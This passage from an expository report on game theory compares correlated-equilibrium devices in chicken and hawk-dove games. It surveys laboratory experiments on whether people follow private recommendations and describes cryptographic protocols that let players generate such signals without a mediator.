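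*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) measures how much a mediator can add by dividing the players' highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium by their highest total in any Nash equilibrium. In games with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, this ratio is never more than 4/3. It gets close to 4/3 in games of chicken where the hawk's payoff is very large and two doves each get almost as much. Suppose a hawk gets 100 against a dove, who gets 1, while two doves get 99 each and two hawks get 0. The best Nash equilibrium total is then 101, but a device that gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except two hawks raises the average total to 133⅓. The gain is much smaller in the example game, where the best device raises the total only from 12 to 12 6/7. A mediator who could force both players to yield could reach 14.

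### When a coin toss is just as good

In standard hawk-dove and snowdrift, where a hawk and a dove together collect as much as two doves, private signals can't raise the average payoff above a coin toss's, because the coin toss already gives the highest possible total. In the formula for the average payoff, 2R − T − S is zero, so p drops out and each player averages R whatever the mediator does, as long as two hawks never meet.

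Forges and Ray describe an experiment for which Bone and colleagues deliberately chose a game of this kind. Its payoffs are 17, 14, 11 and 2, and players who follow the recommendations average 14 with either a coin toss or equal thirds. The experiment could therefore compare public and private recommendations without one offering more money than the other.

Private signals can still change how evenly the players share the total. In snowdrift, a coin toss always leaves one driver to dig alone. With equal thirds, the drivers share the digging a third of the time and are willing to follow this plan if c is at most two thirds of b.

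When T + S is greater than 2R, two doves who meet get less in total than a hawk and a dove, so the coin toss is the better device. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) contains an extreme case, a road crossing with the same payoffs as Roth's except that a crash gives each driver −99 instead of −100. If a private device tells both drivers to stop as often as it can while they still obey it, both stop in 99 meetings out of 101. Each driver then averages 1/101, compared with 1/2 under an ordinary traffic light.

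The table compares the devices in these games and in three games from the previous section. The last column gives the highest average payoff in any correlated equilibrium that treats the players alike.

| T, R, S, P | Mixing | Coin | Equal thirds | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 3, 0 (example game) | 5.4 | 6 | 6.33 | 6.43 |
| 7, 6, 2, 0 | 4.67 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 10, 8, 3, 0 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.14 |
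| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 3, 2, 0, −10 | 1.82 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| 17, 14, 11, 2 | 13.25 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1, 0, 0, −99 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

In the game with a crash payoff of −10, even a mediator who picks each of the three outcomes without a crash a third of the time leaves players worse off than independent mixing, because they both yield too rarely. Independent players both yield in 83% of meetings. The best device has them both yield in 10 meetings out of 12.

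### A signal that makes things worse

The obedience conditions require only that neither player can gain by disobeying alone, and some signals that satisfy them leave both players worse off than the mixed Nash equilibrium does.

The worst such signal for the example game never recommends dove to both players and recommends hawk to both as often as they will obey. Let q be the probability of each outcome with one hawk, which leaves 1 − 2q for two hawks. A player told "hawk" will obey only if 2q ≥ 3(1 − 2q), so q must be at least 3/8. At q = 3/8, both players play hawk in a quarter of meetings, compared with 16% under independent mixing, and each player's average payoff is 12 × 3/8 = 4.5.

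A player who hears "dove" knows that the other has heard "hawk", and yields because that gives 3 and fighting gives 0. A player who hears "hawk" thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has heard it too. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 5.4, so the player has no reason to disobey. Both players would be better off if they ignored the mediator and played the mixed Nash equilibrium, but neither gains by being the only one to do so.

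This equilibrium, like the best private device, leaves some players indifferent. Duffy and Feltovich describe a slightly milder version in which obeying is strictly better. The mediator recommends hawk to both players with probability 0.2 and to each player alone with probability 0.4. A player who hears "hawk" expects 6 from obeying and 5⅔ from yielding. The average payoff is 4.8, still less than the 5.4 from the mixed equilibrium.

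### The range of possible payoffs

If the mediator treats the players alike, two numbers describe any correlated equilibrium: the probability c that both play hawk and the probability d that both play dove. In the example game, each player's average payoff is then

6 − 6c + d.

A collision costs each player 6 compared with a meeting between a hawk and a dove, while a meeting between two doves gains each of them 1. The obedience conditions become 4c + d ≤ 1 for "hawk" and 3c + 7d ≤ 3 for "dove". On a graph of c against d, they enclose a four-sided area, and Amir and colleagues draw the corresponding one for Aumann's game. Its corners in the example game are:

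| | Both hawk | One hawk | Both dove | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best private device | 0 | 57% | 43% | 6.43 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 16% | 48% | 36% | 5.4 |
| Worst private device | 25% | 75% | 0 | 4.5 |

Both players yield more often under the best device than under mixing, and they never collide. All the other equilibria that treat the players alike are weighted averages of these four.

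A mediator can also favour one player. Duffy and Feltovich plot the average payoffs that the players can get in a correlated equilibrium of the example game, which form a four-sided region with corners at (3, 9), (9, 3), (4.5, 4.5) and (6 3/7, 6 3/7). Inside it is a triangle with corners at the payoffs of the three Nash equilibria, (3, 9), (9, 3) and (5.4, 5.4). This triangle is the *convex hull* of those payoffs and contains every pair of average payoffs that the players can get from a lottery over the Nash equilibria. The side from (3, 9) to (9, 3) represents fair and weighted coin tosses, which always give the players a total of 12.

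The whole region has more than three times the area of the triangle. Less than a third of the added area lies beyond the coin-toss line, where the players' total is more than 12, and the rest lies where the total is lower. Private signals therefore allow better results than any lottery over Nash equilibria, but they allow an even wider range of poor ones. We can infer little about whether a signal gives good or poor results from the players' willingness to obey it.

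Calvó-Armengol's *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games* shows that the payoff region has either three or four corners, depending on the game. It has three in standard hawk-dove, where the best private device gives the same average payoff as the coin toss. Private signals therefore add nothing above the line from (0, V) to (V, 0) and can extend the triangle only downwards.

### Five corners

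Different equilibria can give the same payoffs. In the example game, two players each average 5.4 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but also if they follow the coin toss 60% of the time and the worst private device 40% of the time. To tell these equilibria apart, we need the probabilities of all four pairs of actions. These add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth, and the set of correlated equilibria is a three-dimensional solid.

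*On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) describes the set of correlated equilibria in hawk-dove as a triangular bipyramid, which is two three-sided pyramids glued together at the base. The three Nash equilibria are the corners of the shared base, and the base consists of all the lotteries over them. In the example game, one tip is the best private device and the other is the worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the set shrinks to a single point, where both players always play hawk, so a mediator can't change anything.

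The mixed equilibrium is a corner of this solid but lies inside the payoff region. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) explains what this means with a game of chicken whose payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The mixed equilibrium is a poor choice for a mediator who wants a high total payoff, because it gives a total of 4, while equal thirds give 5⅓. But because it is a corner, it is better than every other correlated equilibrium for some other goal, which here is to have both players choose the same action as often as possible. In this report's example game, they do so in 52% of meetings when they mix, and no mediator can achieve more without giving someone a reason to disobey.

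### Finding the best signal by computer

Average payoffs and the obedience conditions are both linear in the probabilities, so finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly even for large games. In a game of conflict, the set of correlated equilibria has only five corners, and the highest total payoff can be found by checking each one, because a linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner.

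Nash equilibria are harder to find because the players act independently, so the probability of each pair of actions is a product of two unknowns. Draisma and colleagues note that finding one is PPAD-complete in general, which places it among the hardest problems in a class for which computer scientists doubt any fast general method exists. This difference in difficulty matters a great deal in larger games, but hardly at all when each player has two actions, because one line of algebra then gives the mixed equilibrium.

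Mediators also become more useful as games grow. Ashlagi and colleagues show that their ratio has no upper limit once there is a third player, or once one of two players has a third action. Rudov and colleagues partly explain this by counting. With n players and two actions each, there are 2n obedience conditions, and a corner of the set of correlated equilibria can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 combinations of actions. If all the players mix independently, all 2ⁿ combinations occur. Two players produce 4 combinations, within the limit of 5, so their mixed equilibrium can be a corner, but three players produce 8, which exceeds the limit of 7. A mixed equilibrium in which three players all randomise is therefore never a corner, so for almost any goal a mediator might have, some correlated equilibrium does better.

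## Laboratory tests of recommendations in chicken

In theory, private signals can earn players more than a coin toss can, but only if both players obey them, and each has reason to obey only if they expect the other to. Economists have tested this by paying people to play chicken and giving each of them advice. When the advice comes from a correlated equilibrium that has a higher expected payoff than independent mixing, people follow it roughly 65% to 80% of the time. They still earn less than the theory predicts, and in some experiments barely more than they would by mixing.

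### Advice with no margin for doubt

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tried to get people to play a correlated equilibrium that pays more than any coin toss. Their version of chicken, as Duffy and Feltovich describe it, had payoffs of 48, 39, 9 and 3. In 75% of rounds they privately recommended hawk to one player and dove to the other, with each player equally likely to hear "hawk". In the remaining 25% they recommended dove to both. If everyone obeyed, each player would average 31.125, compared with 28.5 from a coin toss and 21 from independent mixing. (Duffy and Feltovich give 20.4 for mixing, which doesn't fit the payoffs they list.)

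Subjects obeyed about 80% of the time. They earned much more than the mixed equilibrium predicts, though less than 31.125.

This is the best private device for the game, so a player who hears "dove" does equally well by obeying or playing hawk. If everyone obeys, that player faces a hawk with probability 60%, and both actions average 21. If everyone obeys only 80% of the time, whatever they hear, that probability falls to 56%, and a player who hears "dove" averages 22.2 by obeying and 22.8 by playing hawk. A little doubt that the other player will obey is therefore enough to justify disobeying.

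To test whether this doubt caused disobedience, Cason and Sharma replaced the other player with a robot that always followed its recommendations. Subjects then followed their own recommendations more often. But playing a robot also removes any envy or guilt about the other player's payoff, so in a further treatment Cason and Sharma paid the robot's earnings to another person. Subjects could again care about a human's payoff, but they still had no reason to doubt that the robot would obey. They kept following their recommendations, and Cason and Sharma concluded that disobedience between humans came from uncertainty about what the other player would do, rather than from concern about the other's payoff.

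Even against a robot that always follows its recommendations, a player told to play dove averages 21 from either action. Dove is safer because it gives 9 or 39, while hawk gives 3 or 48, so a risk-averse subject would have had a reason to follow the recommendation.

### Four devices in one game

Cason and Sharma's advice promised more money than mixing, so subjects might have followed it for that reason alone, whether or not it was an equilibrium. Others might simply have wanted to please the experimenters. Duffy and Feltovich separated these possibilities by testing four devices on the example game, whose payoffs are 9, 7, 3 and 0:

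- The "Nash" device is the coin toss.
- The "good" device is equal thirds.
- The "bad" device recommends hawk to both players 20% of the time and to one of them 80% of the time. It is a correlated equilibrium that pays less than mixing.
- The "very good" device recommends dove to both players 80% of the time and hawk to one of them 20% of the time. It promises the most but is not an equilibrium. A player who hears "dove" expects 6.56 from obeying and 8 from playing hawk.

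The subjects were 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, in 16 sessions of 12. They played 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 with advice and 20 without. Half of the sessions started with the advice rounds. Each session used a single device, and the subjects knew its probabilities. After each round with advice, they saw both players' recommendations and choices. The instructions never suggested that following the advice would benefit them, and they took a quiz to check that they knew it was optional.

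| Device | Predicted payoff | Observed payoff | Obedience | Obedience if players ignored the advice and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss ("Nash") | 6.00 | 5.65 | 67% | 50% |
| Equal thirds ("good") | 6.33 | 5.44 | 73% | 53% |
| "Bad" | 4.80 | 5.18 | 54% | 48% |
| "Very good" | 6.80 | 5.35 | 60% | 58% |
| No advice | 5.40 | 5.39 | | |

Without advice, both players chose hawk in 16% of rounds, only one did in 50%, and both yielded in 34%. The mixed equilibrium predicts 16%, 48% and 36%.

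The last column is included because players who ignore the advice still match it about half the time by chance. Under the "very good" device, obedience was barely above this level, and it fell to 51% in the last five rounds. Subjects were therefore not just trying to please the experimenters or following whichever plan offered the highest payoff.

Players mostly ignored the "bad" device too, even though following it is an equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people will follow advice only if doing so is an equilibrium and pays more than the Nash equilibria they could play without it. If this is right, the large region of poor correlated equilibria has little practical importance, because people won't follow the signals that lead to them.

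Disobedience also removed the reason to obey the "bad" device. When subjects heard "hawk", their opponents played hawk about 40% of the time, the rate at which both actions earn the same in the example game, so subjects gained almost nothing by obeying. Advice from the coin toss and equal thirds was still worth following, even though many opponents disobeyed. Under those two devices, subjects' choices earned them 0.43 and 0.47 points a round more than the opposite choices would have.

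### More obedience, less money

In theory, the equal-thirds device gives each player 0.93 points more than the mixed Nash equilibrium, but subjects in the experiment earned only 0.06 more with it than without advice. The coin toss should add 0.6 points and added 0.26. Subjects earned more with the coin toss than with any of the other three devices, though they followed its recommendations less often than those of the equal-thirds device.

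The differences in average payoffs between the devices were not statistically significant. Duffy and Feltovich attribute this to small predicted differences and conservative tests, which treated each session as one observation, giving four per device. The coin's lead may therefore be due to chance. But the way players disobeyed recommendations also favoured the coin, and *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a later experiment.

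| Experiment and device | Obeyed "hawk" | Obeyed "dove" |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Feltovich, coin toss | 57% | 78% |
| Duffy and Feltovich, equal thirds | 74% | 73% |
| Bone and colleagues, coin toss | 69% | 88% |
| Bone and colleagues, equal thirds | 65% | 75% |

Under Duffy and Feltovich's coin toss, most disobedience came from players who heard "hawk" and yielded anyway. If the other player obeyed, both yielded and shared 14 points instead of 12. Disobeying "dove" is much more harmful, because it causes a crash if the other player obeys. Subjects disobeyed "dove" 22% of the time under the coin toss and 27% of the time under equal thirds. Those who heard "hawk" were also more likely to play it under equal thirds. As a result, both players chose hawk in 11% of rounds under the coin toss and 14% under equal thirds.

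In theory, equal thirds has an advantage because two doves meet more often. In the laboratory, two doves met more often under the coin toss (32%) than under equal thirds (28%), even though the coin toss never recommended that both players choose dove.

### Two devices that promise the same

Bone and colleagues compared the coin toss with the equal-thirds device in the game with payoffs of 17, 14, 11 and 2, where each device gives players an expected payoff of 14 if they both follow it. They gave one device to 48 subjects at the University of York and the other to another 48. Each subject played 20 rounds, with opponents changing at random.

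Overall, subjects obeyed 78% of recommendations from the coin toss and 72% from equal thirds. Neither this difference nor the difference for "hawk" alone was significant. But subjects who heard "dove" obeyed significantly more often under the coin toss (88%) than under equal thirds (75%). Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, obedience rose from 76% to 81% under the coin toss and fell from 74% to 69% under equal thirds.

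The number of points lost by disobeying probably explains much of the difference for "dove". A player who loses the coin toss and plays hawk anyway gives up 9 points if the other obeys. Under equal thirds, the other player may also have been told "dove", so a player who disobeys loses only 3 points on average. A player who disobeys "hawk" loses 3 points under either device.

These errors lowered subjects' pay. At 3p a point, subjects earned an average of £7.82 with the coin toss and £7.50 with equal thirds, or about 13.0 and 12.5 points a round. Both are less than the 13.25 points a round that players would average in the mixed equilibrium without advice.

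In this game two players average 14 each unless they crash, in which case both get 2. The earnings imply crashes in about 8% of rounds with the coin and 12% or 13% with equal thirds, compared with 6% in the mixed equilibrium. Players in that equilibrium independently choose hawk a quarter of the time, while the coin toss recommends hawk half the time and equal thirds a third of the time. Recommending hawk more often makes crashes more likely unless almost everyone told to play dove does so. With the coin, 69% of winners and 12% of losers played hawk. At that rate among winners, players would have crashed no more often than in the mixed equilibrium only if no more than about 9% of losers had played hawk.

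This doesn't prove that the advice did harm, because Bone and colleagues had no treatment without recommendations and relied on earlier experiments for that comparison. Without advice, Duffy and Feltovich's subjects came close to the equilibrium proportions in the example game, but the York subjects might still have played hawk more than a quarter of the time.

### How much obedience is a lot?

Economists have drawn different conclusions from similar rates of obedience. Cason and Sharma wrote that "players frequently reject recommendations", although their subjects followed about 80% of them. Duffy and Feltovich considered this pessimistic. Their own subjects obeyed the two useful devices less often, but they emphasised that this level of obedience was still enough to change the distribution of outcomes. They also admitted that the results cast some doubt on correlated equilibrium as a description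 of behaviour, since no device produced the outcomes it was meant to.

Forges and Ray are more favourable, reporting that "a vast majority" of subjects follow a mediator's advice and that correlated equilibrium passes the test. However, Duffy and Feltovich's "bad" recommendations come from a device that is an equilibrium, while the "very good" ones don't, and Forges and Ray's summary wrongly describes the "bad" device as a non-equilibrium. This mistake makes the theory look more successful than it was, because subjects also gave little weight to advice that they could rationally follow according to the theory.

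A raw obedience rate is hard to interpret because people who ignore the advice often match it by chance. One can adjust for this by assuming that some subjects always obey and the rest ignore the advice and play the mixed equilibrium. Cason and Sharma's 80% obedience rate would then mean that about 60% of subjects always obey. That share would be about 57% for Bone and colleagues' coin toss and 33% for their equal thirds. For Duffy and Feltovich's devices, it would be 34% for the coin toss, 43% for equal thirds, 11% for the "bad" device and 5% for the "very good" one.

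Dividing subjects into those who always obey and those who ignore advice is a simplification, but the comparison suggests that advice had a strong effect in these experiments without controlling most people's choices. It also helps explain why economists could describe Cason and Sharma's result so differently, since if about 60% of subjects always obeyed the advice, about 40% ignored it.

### Doubt about the other player

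Cason and Sharma's experiment with robots is the best evidence that people disobey recommendations because they don't trust the other player to obey. It is less certain how much of the disobedience this doubt explains. Cason and Sharma write in their abstract that doubt, rather than social preferences, explains why people disobey when they play other humans. Duffy and Feltovich read the same paper as finding that doubt, social preferences and mistakes all had some effect.

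An experiment by Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta, described by Forges and Ray, also suggests that doubt plays a role. Players in a game with three actions could commit in advance to letting a device choose for them, but fewer than 10% of pairs did so. When subjects were offered a similar lottery as an individual choice, about 70% accepted it. If they had been as willing to accept the device when another player was involved, about half of the pairs should have agreed to use it.

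People also respond to experience, as they would if they were judging whether they could trust others. Duffy and Feltovich's subjects were more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had worked better for them than disobeying in earlier rounds, although this explained little of the variation. Anbarcı and colleagues similarly found that subjects playing battle of the sexes were usually more likely to follow a recommendation if following the previous one had been, or would have been, the better choice. For recommendations to take the smaller payoff, the difference sometimes reached 30 percentage points.

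Doubt explains less well why some players who won Duffy and Feltovich's coin toss then yielded. In the example game, a winner does better by yielding only if more than 40% of losers refuse to yield, and 22% did. Subjects could have learned this, because they saw both recommendations and both actions after every round, but even in the last five rounds only 61% of winners played hawk.

### Working out the odds

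A player who receives the private recommendation "dove" has to work out how likely it is that the other player received "hawk". People are often bad at this kind of calculation, and a referee suggested to Duffy and Feltovich that this might explain their results. Under the coin toss and equal thirds, the probabilities are always 0, 1/2 or 1. Under the "bad" device they can be 1/3 or 2/3, and under the "very good" device 1/9 or 8/9. Subjects gave the least attention to the devices with the hardest arithmetic, and the experiment can't rule out that the arithmetic was the reason.

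But this can't fully explain disobedience, because 43% of players who were told "hawk" after the coin toss disobeyed, even though they knew for certain that the other player had been told "dove".

Better instructions don't seem to help much either. Bone and colleagues told their subjects what each recommendation implied about the other player's, and that they would earn more on average by obeying if the other player obeyed. Under equal thirds their subjects obeyed 72% of the time, compared with 73% for Duffy and Feltovich's, who had to work this out for themselves. Disobeying "dove" also lowered a subject's payoff by much more in the York game, 3 points compared with half a point. The comparison is rough because the games differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that confusion about the odds was the main problem.

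People may learn to use recommendations by trial and error, without calculating conditional probabilities. In *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy (2019) simulated players who knew neither the device's probabilities nor that the other player was receiving advice. Each simulated player kept 180 strategies, which specified how often to obey the advice and what to do otherwise. The program scored each strategy by what it would have earned in the last two rounds, kept the better ones and occasionally altered them at random. The simulated players learned to use the advice in much the same way as Duffy and Feltovich's human subjects.

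### The attraction of both yielding

In both chicken experiments with a coin toss, the winner was more likely to disobey than the loser. This is surprising if people disobey only because they dislike losing, since the winner is offered the highest payoff in the game.

In Anbarcı and colleagues' battle of the sexes experiment, favoured players followed their advice about 90% of the time, while the winners of the coin toss in chicken did so 57% and 69% of the time. If a favoured player disobeys in battle of the sexes and the other player obeys, both get nothing. In chicken, a favoured player who does the same still gets 7 instead of 9 in the example game, or 14 instead of 17 in Bone and colleagues' game, and the other player gets much more than if both had obeyed.

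Bone and colleagues suggest that people who dislike inequality may be aiming for the outcome where both players yield. In a parallel study, they gave advice based on a coin toss in several games that differed in the payoff when both players yielded. Both players yielded more often in some games than in others, which the researchers take as further evidence that people who disobey the advice are aiming for that outcome.

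Caution may also explain why some winners yield. Bone and colleagues point out that dove may look like the better action in their game whatever the other player does, because hawk gains only 3 points against a dove and loses 9 against another hawk. Moderate risk aversion would also be enough to explain the winners who yield in the example game. With 22% of losers refusing to yield, a winner who plays hawk gets 9 most of the time and sometimes 0, for an average of 7. A winner who plays dove gets 7 or 3, for an average of 6.1. Someone who valued payoffs by their square roots, a standard way to model risk aversion, would choose dove.

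We can't tell from these experiments whether winners yield out of generosity or caution, because yielding both helps the loser and avoids a crash. Cason and Sharma's method of pairing players with robots that always follow their recommendations could separate the two motives. A winner would then have no reason to fear a crash, so one who still yielded when a person received the robot's earnings would probably be doing it to help that person.

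### Accepting the smaller payoff

Anbarcı and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly that some people refuse to accept a smaller payoff than the other player's. They used six versions of battle of the sexes to separate two possible reasons for refusing, that the gap between the players' payoffs is large and that a player loses little by disobeying the recommendation.

| Payoffs if both obey | Gap | Cost of refusing the smaller payoff | Share who accepted it |
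|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 10 and 1 | 9 | 1 | 47% |
| 13 and 1 | 12 | 1 | 41% |
| 10 and 4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 13 and 7 | 6 | 7 | 79% |
| 10 and 7 | 3 | 7 | 84% |

In the first three games the smaller payoff is always 1, so refusing it costs the same in each. People still refuse it more often as the other player's payoff grows, which a player who cared only about their own money would have no reason to do. In the games with a gap of 6, people accept the smaller payoff more often when refusing it costs more.

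In another part of the experiment, the computer picked one player in each pair to decide whether both would receive recommendations. Despite the unfairness, these players asked for them 78% of the time, with no clear difference between the games. In every game, players advised to take the smaller payoff did so more often than when pairs had no choice about receiving advice. However, this part always came last, so greater experience may explain the increase.

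For the example game, Anbarcı and colleagues' model implies that about 40% of those who lose a coin toss will refuse to yield, but only 22% of the losers in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment refused. In the York game, a loser who refuses to yield gives up 9 points, and the payoff gap is still 6 points, so losers should refuse only if avoiding each point of disadvantage is worth more than 1.5 points to them. The estimate behind the 40% figure implies that this is true of at most 10% of people, and 12% refused. The model correctly predicts fewer refusals in the York game than in the example game.

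People obeyed "dove" less often under equal thirds than under the coin toss in both experiments, 73% compared with 78% in Pittsburgh and 75% compared with 88% in York. Because the advice under equal thirds is private, a player who hears "dove" doesn't know whether they will end up behind. That uncertainty makes "dove" easier to accept, but it also reduces the expected loss from disobeying. In the example game, a loser who refuses to yield after a coin toss gives up 3 points if the winner obeys, while a player who disobeys "dove" under equal thirds gives up only half a point on average.

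## Producing the signal without a mediator

In the laboratory, a computer drew the recommendations, and the players had little reason to distrust it. Two players without a mediator may not have a coin they both trust. If player 1 supplies the coin, player 2 may wonder whether it is weighted. They can avoid this problem by producing the random result together.

### A lottery that neither player can rig

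Each player secretly writes down 0 or 1, and both show their numbers at the same moment. If the numbers match, player 1 plays hawk and player 2 plays dove. If they differ, the roles are reversed. This procedure is called a *jointly controlled lottery*. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2002) traces it to a 1968 paper by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns.

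Either player can make the lottery fair by picking 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the other player does. If player 1 does this and player 2 picks 1 with probability r, both pick 1 with probability r/2 and both pick 0 with probability (1 − r)/2. Their picks therefore match with probability 1/2, whatever r is. The same argument holds with the players swapped.

If one player picks fairly, the other becomes the hawk half the time whatever they write, so neither has a positive reason to pick fairly. The mixed Nash equilibrium has the same weakness, but it does less harm here because the numbers always either match or differ, so there is exactly one hawk and the players never collide. Still, if player 1 writes 1 in 70% of meetings and player 2 notices, player 2 will always write 0 and be the hawk in those meetings. In the example game, player 2 then averages 7.2 and player 1 only 4.8.

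Gerardi describes a version that can produce any odds. Each player announces a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two, subtracting 1 if the total is more than 1. For example, announcing 0.7 and 0.6 gives 0.3. If either player picks uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random. The players could agree that player 1 is the hawk whenever the result is at most 0.9, or use the result to choose among all three Nash equilibria.

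### When one player reveals second

If player 1 shows a number first, player 2 can write the opposite and always be the hawk. Player 1 then gets 3 every time in the example game, less than the 5.4 from independent mixing.

The players can use a sealed envelope to keep either number from depending on the other. Player 1 puts a number in the envelope and hands it over, player 2 announces a number, and they open the envelope. Player 2 can't see player 1's number before choosing, and player 1 can't change it afterwards. Players who are far apart can use a cryptographic commitment instead. Player 1 attaches a long random string to the number and sends a scrambled version of both. After player 2 announces a number, player 1 sends the original number and string, and player 2 scrambles them the same way to check that the result matches what player 1 sent earlier.

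Player 1 still learns the result first and could refuse to reveal a losing number. The players can agree that refusing counts as losing, in which case player 2 plays hawk. This threat is credible because player 2 wants to play hawk if player 1 is going to yield. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, make lotteries over Nash equilibria stable in this way, by giving anyone who breaks off the procedure the Nash equilibrium that is worst for them.

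Players who speak in turn need some cryptography to produce the signal themselves. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, 2013) shows this with a borderline game of chicken in which T = 4, R = 1 and both S and P are 0. If two players with limited computing power can reach the coin toss's average payoff of 2 each by talking, then one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

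### Why open talk can't replace private signals

Two players who only talk to each other can produce a coin toss, but not Aumann's three-outcome device, because both hear the whole conversation. Each can still randomise privately, but those choices are independent given the conversation, so the players are again limited to lotteries over Nash equilibria.

Talking for longer doesn't help in chicken, because both players know all the payoffs, and even a very long conversation leaves them both knowing everything that either has said. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, show that long conversations can achieve more than a single message in some games, and they work out the possible payoffs when one player is better informed.

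A dealer can do better because cards can change hands face down. To do the same without a dealer, the players need a way to pass on information that the person carrying it can't read.

### Helpers who don't know the result

In *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992), Bárány proved that four or more people can replace a mediator just by talking, provided that some of them can talk privately. The game itself may have only two players. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin point out in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000) that the others can help the two players hide information from each other.

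Gerardi gives a simplified scheme that we can adapt to chicken. The first helper secretly assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the outcomes hawk-dove, dove-hawk and dove-dove in a random order. The second helper secretly picks a number. That number determines the outcome, but the first helper doesn't know which number was picked and the second doesn't know what it stands for.

The two helpers still have to tell player 1 what to do. The first helper gives the second a table that turns each number into a code word, and gives player 1 a key that turns each code word into "hawk" or "dove". The second helper sends player 1 the code word for the chosen number, and player 1 looks it up in the key. The helpers then do the same for player 2 with new code words. Each player learns only their own action, and neither helper learns the outcome.

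A dishonest helper could send the wrong code word. In Bárány's scheme, two people send each message, so the receiver can spot a lie when the two versions differ. Everyone then checks the past messages, identifies the liar and punishes them by holding their payoff as low as possible. Gerardi objects that the receiver may not want to report the lie, and that the others may not want to carry out the punishment. His own scheme needs at least five people, three of whom send each message. The receiver believes the majority, so one liar can't change what the receiver believes. Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, bring the number back down to four without relying on threats that people wouldn't carry out.

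These schemes work for probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers, such as 1/3 or 2/7. Ben-Porath (1998), in *Correlation Without Mediation*, makes the same assumption and adds two conditions. Each player must have at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs, and the plan must give each player more than their lowest one. Players can then get as close to the plan as they like without a mediator. Equal thirds in the example game meets both conditions, since it gives each player 6⅓ and a player's worst Nash equilibrium gives 3.

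### Encryption in place of the mediator

Dodis and colleagues found a way for two players to produce the signal without a mediator. To give hawk-dove, dove-hawk and dove-dove a probability of one third each, the players start with the same list of these three outcomes.

1. Player 1 shuffles the list, encrypts each action separately and sends it to player 2.
2. Player 2 picks one outcome at random and re-encrypts player 1's action, so that player 1 can't tell where on the list it came from. Player 2 sends this action back.
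3. Player 1 decrypts it and learns what to do.
4. Player 1 tells player 2 how to read player 2's action in all three outcomes. Player 2 looks at the one for the chosen outcome.

Player 2 sees one "hawk" and two "doves" in a random order, but can't read player 1's actions. The players use *zero-knowledge proofs* to prove to each other that they have followed the steps without revealing anything else.

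The same approach works for every correlated equilibrium of every two-player game if the players can communicate before the game, their computing power is limited, and secure two-party protocols exist. The result is a slightly weaker kind of Nash equilibrium, in which a player might gain a negligible amount by cheating, because there is always a tiny chance of guessing the other's key.

Player 1 learns their action first and might want to stop the protocol after seeing "dove". Dodis and colleagues deter this by having the other player hold a cheat to the lowest payoff possible. In the example game, player 2 does this by playing hawk, which leaves player 1 with at most 3. If the signal gives each outcome except hawk-hawk a probability of one third, a player who sees "dove" expects 5 by continuing, so continuing is better.

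Such threats aren't always believable, because carrying them out can also hurt the punisher. Hubáček and colleagues prove that in some games with four or more actions per player, this problem prevents any cryptographic conversation from achieving certain payoffs that a mediator could achieve. Chicken doesn't have this problem. If the cheat yields, the punisher gets the best payoff in the game and the cheat gets S, and no recommendation in a correlated equilibrium is worth less than S.

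Producing private signals takes stronger cryptography than a coin toss does. In a game of chicken with payoffs of 21, 15, 6 and 0, the coin toss gives each player an average of 13.5, while an equal chance of each outcome except hawk-hawk gives 14. Hubáček and colleagues show that two players can reach 14 by talking only if *oblivious transfer* is possible. In one form of this, a message arrives half the time and the sender doesn't find out whether it did. The signals in the game are similar, because a player who hears "hawk" knows the other heard "dove", but a player who hears "dove" doesn't know whether the other player knows that.

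Players who can put down money don't need private signals. Hubáček and Yeo (2026), in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, have both players leave a deposit with a program on a blockchain, which publicly announces what each should do. Each player gets their deposit back only if the other confirms that they complied. In Aumann's game, the program could require a deposit of 2 and always tell both players to yield. A player who played hawk instead would gain 1 but lose the deposit, so both would yield and get 6 each, more than the 5¼ each gets from the best device that sends private signals.

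The deposit achieves this by changing the payoffs, but it also means a player could extort the other by demanding a bribe for confirming. Hubáček and Yeo argue that their scheme resists extortion through smart contracts if it recommends only outcomes that give both players equal payoffs, and if victims can identify the extortionist and go to court.

Players can also ignore any conversation and play as they would have without it. Kar, Ray and Serrano (2005), in *Multiple Equilibria as a Difficulty in Understanding Correlated Distributions*, imagine a designer who knows the game is chicken but not its exact payoffs. For each possible set of payoffs, the designer has chosen a correlated equilibrium that avoids collisions but gives some chance to each of the other three outcomes. They prove that no procedure can make the chosen equilibrium the only Nash equilibrium outcome for every set of payoffs.

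### Correlation without a device

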